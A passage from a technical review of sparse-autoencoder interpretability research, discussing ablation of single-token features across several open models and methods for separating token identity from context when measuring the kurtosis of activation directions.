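| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
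| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

The researchers rank all tokens before and after the deletion by applying the model's output matrix to the same layer's activations. Recovery is the share of features whose token has a rank after the deletion that is at most twice its rank before.

Most of the median changes are tiny. If the other logits stayed the same, a change of −0.0024 would lower a token's odds by about 0.2%, while Llama's −0.3744 would lower them by about 31%. The averages are larger than the medians because deleting some features changes the logit much more than deleting others. Across all six models, deleting a feature for a number lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns.

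A logit scores a candidate for the next token, not the current one. When Cho and colleagues delete the "zebra" feature at an occurrence of "zebra" and check the logit for "zebra", they measure how strongly the model expects the same word again. A model could use the feature mainly to predict "crossing" or "stripes", and this test would miss that use.

Some of the effect may also come directly from the architecture. GPT-2 and the Gemma models have tied weights, so the row that represents "zebra" at the input is also used to compute its logit at the output. Ignoring the final normalization, subtracting $f_i w_i$ changes the logit directly by $-f_i\langle w_i, e_t\rangle$. Since the detector selects features whose directions point towards $e_t$, this direct change is negative even if no later layer uses the feature.

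Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing single-token features with other features whose directions were as close as possible to the same token's embedding. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. However, good matches were scarce, and most of the comparison features were less well aligned than the single-token features. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for single-token features. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was significant in four of five layers when the comparison was restricted to near-exact matches. Alignment therefore doesn't explain the whole effect in these layers, but it could explain a sizeable part of it in some.

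In the Gemma models, deleting a feature generally changed the final logit more at later layers. In Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs, the average change was −0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.182 in the last. Deletions in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed. Anything subtracted from the residual stream is also missing at every later layer unless something restores it, so this disruption doesn't necessarily mean that later layers read the deleted feature.

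### Differences between SAE families

By the three criteria, single-token features are 46 times as prevalent in Gemma 2 9B with GemmaScope as in Llama 3.1 8B with LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues calculate prevalence by dividing the count across all layers by the number of features in one layer. Their rounded figures imply about 23 single-token features in Gemma and one in Llama. They attribute LlamaScope's near-zero count to a conversion step that changed how strongly its features activate. Most of the gap disappears with the detector based on directions, which finds 3,759 single-token features in Gemma (0.55% of all features) and 2,872 in Llama (0.27%).

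The causal results also differ between families. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, deletions in at least 92% of layers significantly changed what the researchers could read from at least one later layer. With LlamaScope, deletions in only 31% to 34% of layers did so, and recovery was almost complete. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, because other features can supply the same token information.

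The abstract presents this as a contrast on the same base model, but the full-depth experiments test LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the other two families only on Gemma models. The contrast could therefore come from differences between the models. The redundant features in Llama also produced the largest median drop in the logit, so the two measures of importance give conflicting results.

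Comparisons within one model are more informative. For 627 matched pairs of features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK features had a larger effect on later layers than GemmaScope features for the same token. Deleting the feature for "al" in layer 22 lowered the token's logit by 2.72 under BatchTopK but by only 0.38 under GemmaScope. Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal size in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B and found that the JumpReLU features had the larger effect on the token's rank. GemmaScope also uses JumpReLU, so the activation function can't explain why BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features.

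The effect of deleting a feature also depends on how many features the SAE may use at once. In the same layer, deleting a single-token feature lowered the logit by 0.152 on average when a TopK SAE could use 25 features per position, but by only 0.036 when it could use 100. The model and its activations were identical in both cases. The larger allowance probably lets the SAE spread one token's signal over several features, so deleting one removes less of it.

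### Artefacts of the data or features of the model?

Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that token features reflect the statistics of the training text more than interesting behaviour in the model. On their project page, they call these "distribution-dependent features", but they also describe the lookup table as forcing the SAE to use directions "we know to be useful". The two descriptions are compatible, since a token's direction can matter to the model even if an SAE gives it a feature only because the token is common.

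The case for an artefact is strongest for the number of SAE features that respond to tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) trained several SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the same billion tokens of text. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE reconstructed the activation at each position, while another reconstructed the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. In a blinded test on 1,000 randomly chosen features from each, 17.2% of the ordinary SAE's features had a stable meaning that no surface rule could explain, compared with 34.8% for the passage SAE. The model and the text were the same, so the difference came from what each SAE was trained to reconstruct. Averaging favours topics because a word that occurs once in a 128-token passage contributes less than 1% of the average.

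SAEs also find token features in untrained networks, which adds to this case. But a trained model must represent the current token to predict the next one, and the lookup vectors show that the current token's identity is still easy to read in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. A commenter on *Tokenized SAEs* pointed out that known token directions could help researchers trace how a model works. If a later feature reads only from the direction for "9", it receives information only about the current token. But if all number tokens have nearly the same direction, the later feature may be detecting numbers in general rather than "9".

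Ablation can show that removing a feature changes a particular output more than removing a comparable feature does. Cho and colleagues showed this for most of the layers they tested, which is good evidence against the view that single-token features are inert by-products of SAE training. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information. Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's normal role when the effect is large, since subtracting the feature may produce an activation that never occurs in ordinary text.

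Ablation can't show why an SAE learned a feature or why a direction has heavy tails. Kurtosis depends on the projections and on how often each token occurs, so a token direction that no later layer used could have the same kurtosis as one the model relied on. To test whether frequency determines which features an SAE learns, researchers would have to change the SAE's training data. They could train two SAEs on the same model, one on ordinary text and one on a sample with more even token frequencies, then delete the features for the same tokens in each. If the number of token features changed but the combined effect of deleting all the features for a token stayed the same, this would mean that frequency determines how the SAE divides its dictionary, not what the model uses.

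## Separating token identity from context in a kurtosis measurement

A researcher can work out how much of a direction's kurtosis comes from token identity by splitting each projection into the average for its token and a remainder. This doesn't require retraining or altering the model. The derivations and numbers below are original calculations unless credited to a named work, and those for GPT-2 Small assume idealised Zipfian frequencies.

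### Splitting the fourth moment

Let $z$ be the projection at one occurrence, after subtracting the overall mean. Write $z = m + e$, where $m$ is the average of $z$ over all occurrences of the same token and $e$ is the remainder. For an occurrence of "bank", $m$ is the average for "bank" across all its contexts, and $e$ is this occurrence's distance from that average. For each token the remainder has mean zero. Let $v$, $s$ and $f$ be its second, third and fourth moments given the token. Expanding the fourth power gives

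$$E[z^4] = E[m^4] + 6E[m^2 v] + 4E[m s] + E[f].$$

The term $4E[m^3e]$ vanishes because $e$ averages to zero for every token. The variance splits into $E[m^2] + E[v]$, so the token share of variance is $b = E[m^2]/E[z^2]$.

Now scale $z$ to have variance 1, and let $K_m$ and $K_e$ be the excess kurtosis of $m$ and $e$ over running text. Subtracting 3 and collecting terms gives

$$\kappa = b^2K_m + (1-b)^2K_e + 6\,\mathrm{Cov}(m^2, v) + 4E[ms].$$

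If $m$ and $e$ are independent, the last two terms are zero and

$$\kappa = b^2K_m + (1-b)^2K_e.$$

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, derive the same rule for a signal mixed with Gaussian noise, where $K_e$ is zero.

If $b = 0.5$, $K_m = 300$ and $K_e = 2$, the excess kurtosis is 0.25 × 300 + 0.25 × 2 = 75.5. Token identity supplies half of the variance but more than 99% of the excess kurtosis. If $b$ drops to 0.1, the excess kurtosis falls to 4.6, and token identity still supplies about 65% of it. At $b = 0.05$, its share is about 29%.

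### When the response needs both token and context

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose "bank" makes up 0.1% of a text, and a direction responds only to the half of its occurrences that mean a financial institution. The projection is $A$ at those occurrences and 0 everywhere else. The average for "bank" is then $A/2$, and the remainder is $A/2$ or $-A/2$. The excess kurtosis is about 2,000, of which $b^2K_m$ and $(1-b)^2K_e$ contribute 250 each. The other 1,500 comes from the covariance term.

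Neither the token nor the context produces this response alone, so the 1,500 can't be divided between them in a principled way. A measurement should report the interaction separately. The problem is smaller if the token nearly always triggers the response. If 90% of the occurrences of "bank" triggered it, the token average would account for about 73% of the kurtosis.

Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small in a paragraph that uses both its financial and river senses. At "grassy bank", a component labelled "Financial" was among the five strongest in layers 6 and 8, but not in layer 10. A token average would produce this financial component, since "bank" is often used in that sense. However, the paragraph had already mentioned depositing a check, so earlier context could also be responsible.

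They also plotted a financial component from layer 6 across a sentence about a bank. It stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". They take this as a sign that it follows financial context and not just one word. But these are all financial words, so a direction that gave each of them a high score in any context would produce much the same plot. Subtracting the token averages would show whether any effect of context remained.

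### Estimating the token averages

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured the between-token share of the total variance, which is the average of $b$ over a set of perpendicular directions, weighted by each direction's variance. The share falls with depth. In GPT-2, this happens even though the between-token variance itself keeps growing until the final layer, because the variance from context grows faster.

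An average over the whole space doesn't give $b$ for any one direction, and $b$ may be much higher in the directions that ICA selects. Measuring $b$ directly takes little storage, because it requires only the number of occurrences and the sums of $z$, $z^2$, $z^3$ and $z^4$ for each token and direction. For 768 components and GPT-2's whole vocabulary, that is about 155 million numbers.

Rare tokens are the main difficulty. In a sample of a million token occurrences, about 15% belong to tokens that appear fewer than ten times. Even in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's sample of 12 million, "his" occurs 94,718 times but "anarchy" only 12 times. If a token occurs once, its estimated average equals its only value, so the remainder is exactly zero and any effect of context is counted as token identity. If a token occurs ten times and context makes one occurrence extreme, subtracting the average removes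 about a third of that outlier's fourth power. With a hundred occurrences, it removes about 4%.

Estimating the averages on one half of the text and subtracting them on the other half avoids this, because an outlier can't influence the average subtracted from it. But some tokens will be missing from the first half, and if the overall mean is used in place of their averages, their token effects stay in the remainder. Using the same text for both steps therefore tends to overstate the token part, while splitting tends to understate it, so the two results give a rough range. The per-token lookup vectors that Dooms and Wilhelm trained would be another source of averages.

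Even with perfect averages, the split would measure the part of an activation that the current token predicts, which is not quite the same as the part the model computed from that token alone. A word such as "touchdown" appears almost entirely in writing about sport, so its average activation in a late layer includes information that attention usually brings in from the surrounding text. Conversely, a component that fires on "York" after "New" depends on a fixed pair of tokens, but the split counts part of its response as context.

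### Changing the weights

Subtracting averages removes token identity. Changing how much each token counts removes only the skew in frequencies, so it answers a different question.

Zipfian whitening, which Yokoi and colleagues proposed, shows how much weights can matter. It takes a static embedding matrix and whitens it as running text would. The procedure has three steps:

- Subtract the frequency-weighted mean $\mu = \sum_t p_t e_t$ from every row, giving $x_t$.
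- Multiply each $x_t$ by $\sqrt{p_t}$, stack the results into a matrix, and find its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V'$.
- Replace each row $x_t$ with $x_t V\Sigma^{-1}$.

Ordinary whitening of the matrix does the same with every $p_t$ equal. Yokoi and colleagues compared the two on STS-B, a benchmark that compares a model's judgements of sentence similarity with human ones. The scores, multiplied by 100, were:

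| Embeddings | Untreated | Whitening, each word counted once | Zipfian whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

The weights also changed how useful isotropy appeared to be. Across the static embeddings tested, the rank correlation between STS-B scores and isotropy (how evenly variance was spread over directions) was 0.90 with frequency weights and −0.21 without them.

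BERT and RoBERTa produce a different vector each time a word occurs, so ordinary whitening of their activations already weights each word by its frequency, as Zipfian whitening does. The same is true of Liu and Han's residual-stream data. To weight all words equally, Yokoi and colleagues divided each vector by its word's frequency.

These task scores don't measure how heavy the tails are. Whitening with either set of weights leaves a token's heavy tail in place, as long as the kurtosis calculation still counts every occurrence. To give each distinct token equal total weight in that calculation, a researcher would weight each occurrence by one over its token's count when computing the moments, without scaling the activation. For random static embeddings, this would reduce the highest kurtosis from about 365 to about 12. A large drop in a trained model would suggest that frequency mattered,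 but it wouldn't be conclusive. The weights also favour rare words, which are often tied to particular topics, so they would change the kurtosis of contextual directions too. The result would also depend heavily on tokens seen once or twice.

### Editing the text or the sample

Deleting common words before running the model also flattens frequencies, but it damages the context. If "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "cat sat mat", the activations for all three remaining words may change. A fall in kurtosis could then come from the flatter frequencies or from text unlike the model's training data.

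It is safer to run the model on intact text and thin out the positions afterwards. Keeping at most ten occurrences of each token would leave roughly 235,000 positions out of a million. The most common token would then outnumber the rarest by about 6 to 1, down from 50,000 to 1. But most of the discarded positions hold common words, whose activations vary most between contexts according to Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, so thinning also removes a lot of contextual variation.

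Dropping the most frequent tokens entirely has the same drawback and does less than one might expect. The single-token bound for GPT-2 Small changes as follows:

| Tokens dropped | Share of text removed | Highest bound on excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 365 |
| Top 10 | 26% | 275 |
| Top 100 | 45% | 220 |
| Top 1,000 | 66% | 110 |

Removing some tokens increases each remaining token's share of the data, so the most common of those become the main source of the heavy tails. Filtering with a list of stop words, the usual choice, would leave most of the effect in place.

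Shuffling, the reverse of flattening, keeps every token's frequency but breaks the word order. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared original and shuffled text using both MLP neurons and SAE features. The distributions of activation entropy and of how often each feature was selected were nearly the same for both kinds of text, which suggests that these statistics depend mostly on which words are present. But the study looked at features associated with particular languages, which are easy to identify from individual words, and it didn't report kurtosis. Shuffling within a passage also leaves its topic intact, so a component that responds to gaming vocabulary could still appear in the shuffled text.

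A stricter control replaces the model with random vectors, assigning one to each token and reusing it wherever that token occurs in a real text. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) used such a baseline, with 768 numbers per word, to judge how well language models predict brain scans. Unlike the embeddings that Heap and colleagues resampled at each occurrence, this baseline keeps token identity and real frequencies while removing context. It also removes everything the model learned about tokens, including the lengths of their embeddings and the similarity between "cat" and "cats". Both affect kurtosis, so the baseline shows how frequency can affect the kurtosis of arbitrary vectors, but not how it affects that of the model's own vectors.

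### Why random directions are too weak a baseline

Liu and Han used 32,768 random directions per layer as their baseline. Random directions can look nearly Gaussian even when the data contain token-aligned directions with extreme kurtosis.

Suppose whitened data in 768 dimensions has one token-aligned direction with an excess kurtosis of 365, and everything perpendicular to it is independent Gaussian noise. The dilution rule then gives a direction at angle $\theta$ to the token-aligned one an excess kurtosis of $365\cos^4\theta$. Among 32,768 random directions, the best aligned would have a cosine of about 0.15, which gives an excess kurtosis of only 0.2. ICA instead searches for the least Gaussian directions, so it is likely to find some token-aligned ones if they exist.

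The search can also find structure in pure noise, a problem statisticians have studied. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) considers Gaussian data as the number of dimensions and the sample size both grow. Every projection looks Gaussian if the samples far outnumber the dimensions, but if the dimensions far outnumber the samples, some projection can approximate any distribution. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023) finds a similar divide. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and Liu and Han used a million samples, so noise is a minor concern there.

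Measuring kurtosis on new text would identify directions whose high kurtosis comes from noise. Grozavescu and Girolami found that splitting the sample does this, although it doesn't help find the right direction. But new text can't identify token-aligned directions. "After" is about as common in the new text as in the old, so its direction will have heavy tails in both. Running ICA on Gaussian noise wouldn't identify them either, since the noise contains no tokens.

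### The same search on token-only data

The fair comparison runs the same search on data that contain only token identity. The simplest version replaces each activation with the average activation for its token in that layer, then repeats the normalization, whitening and ICA with the same settings. This preserves the model's own embedding lengths and similarities and the real token frequencies.

However, this version has $b = 1$ in every direction, so its kurtosis may be higher than that of the real activations simply because context no longer dilutes it. Adding Gaussian noise to each average, with the covariance of the real remainders pooled over all tokens, gives a closer match. The artificial data then have the same covariance as the real data and the same token share of variance in every direction. Their excess kurtosis along any direction is $b^2K_m$.

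If the search finds higher kurtosis in real activations, the excess would have to come from the shape of the remainders or from their interaction with the token. Rich context could cause this, but so could remainders that are merely wider for some tokens than for others. Scaling each token's noise to match that token's variance would account for part of the effect of differing widths, at least for tokens common enough to give a good estimate.

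The comparison could matter a great deal for Liu and Han's audit, where most values lie between 10 and 100. Suppose the token averages behaved like random embeddings, with a highest excess kurtosis of 365. The highest value in the artificial data would still be about 91 if context supplied half the variance in every direction, and about 15 if it supplied 80%. Token identity could therefore produce many values in that range without any heavy-tailed contribution from context, although the annotators' examples show that some components do respond to context.

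For that reason, matching the overall list of kurtosis values wouldn't show what any single component encodes. The moment split can show this for each component. Running ICA again on the remainders after subtracting the token averages would also help, because measuring the remainders only along the original components could miss heavy-tailed contextual directions. ICA chose those components from activations that still included the token part.

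A literature search in October 2026 found no study that ran this matched comparison on a language model. Liu and Han's ICA on embedding matrices comes closest, but it gives every row equal weight. Repeating it with each row weighted by its token's frequency would supply the missing baseline for the embedding layer, and the token averages would do the same for the later layers.
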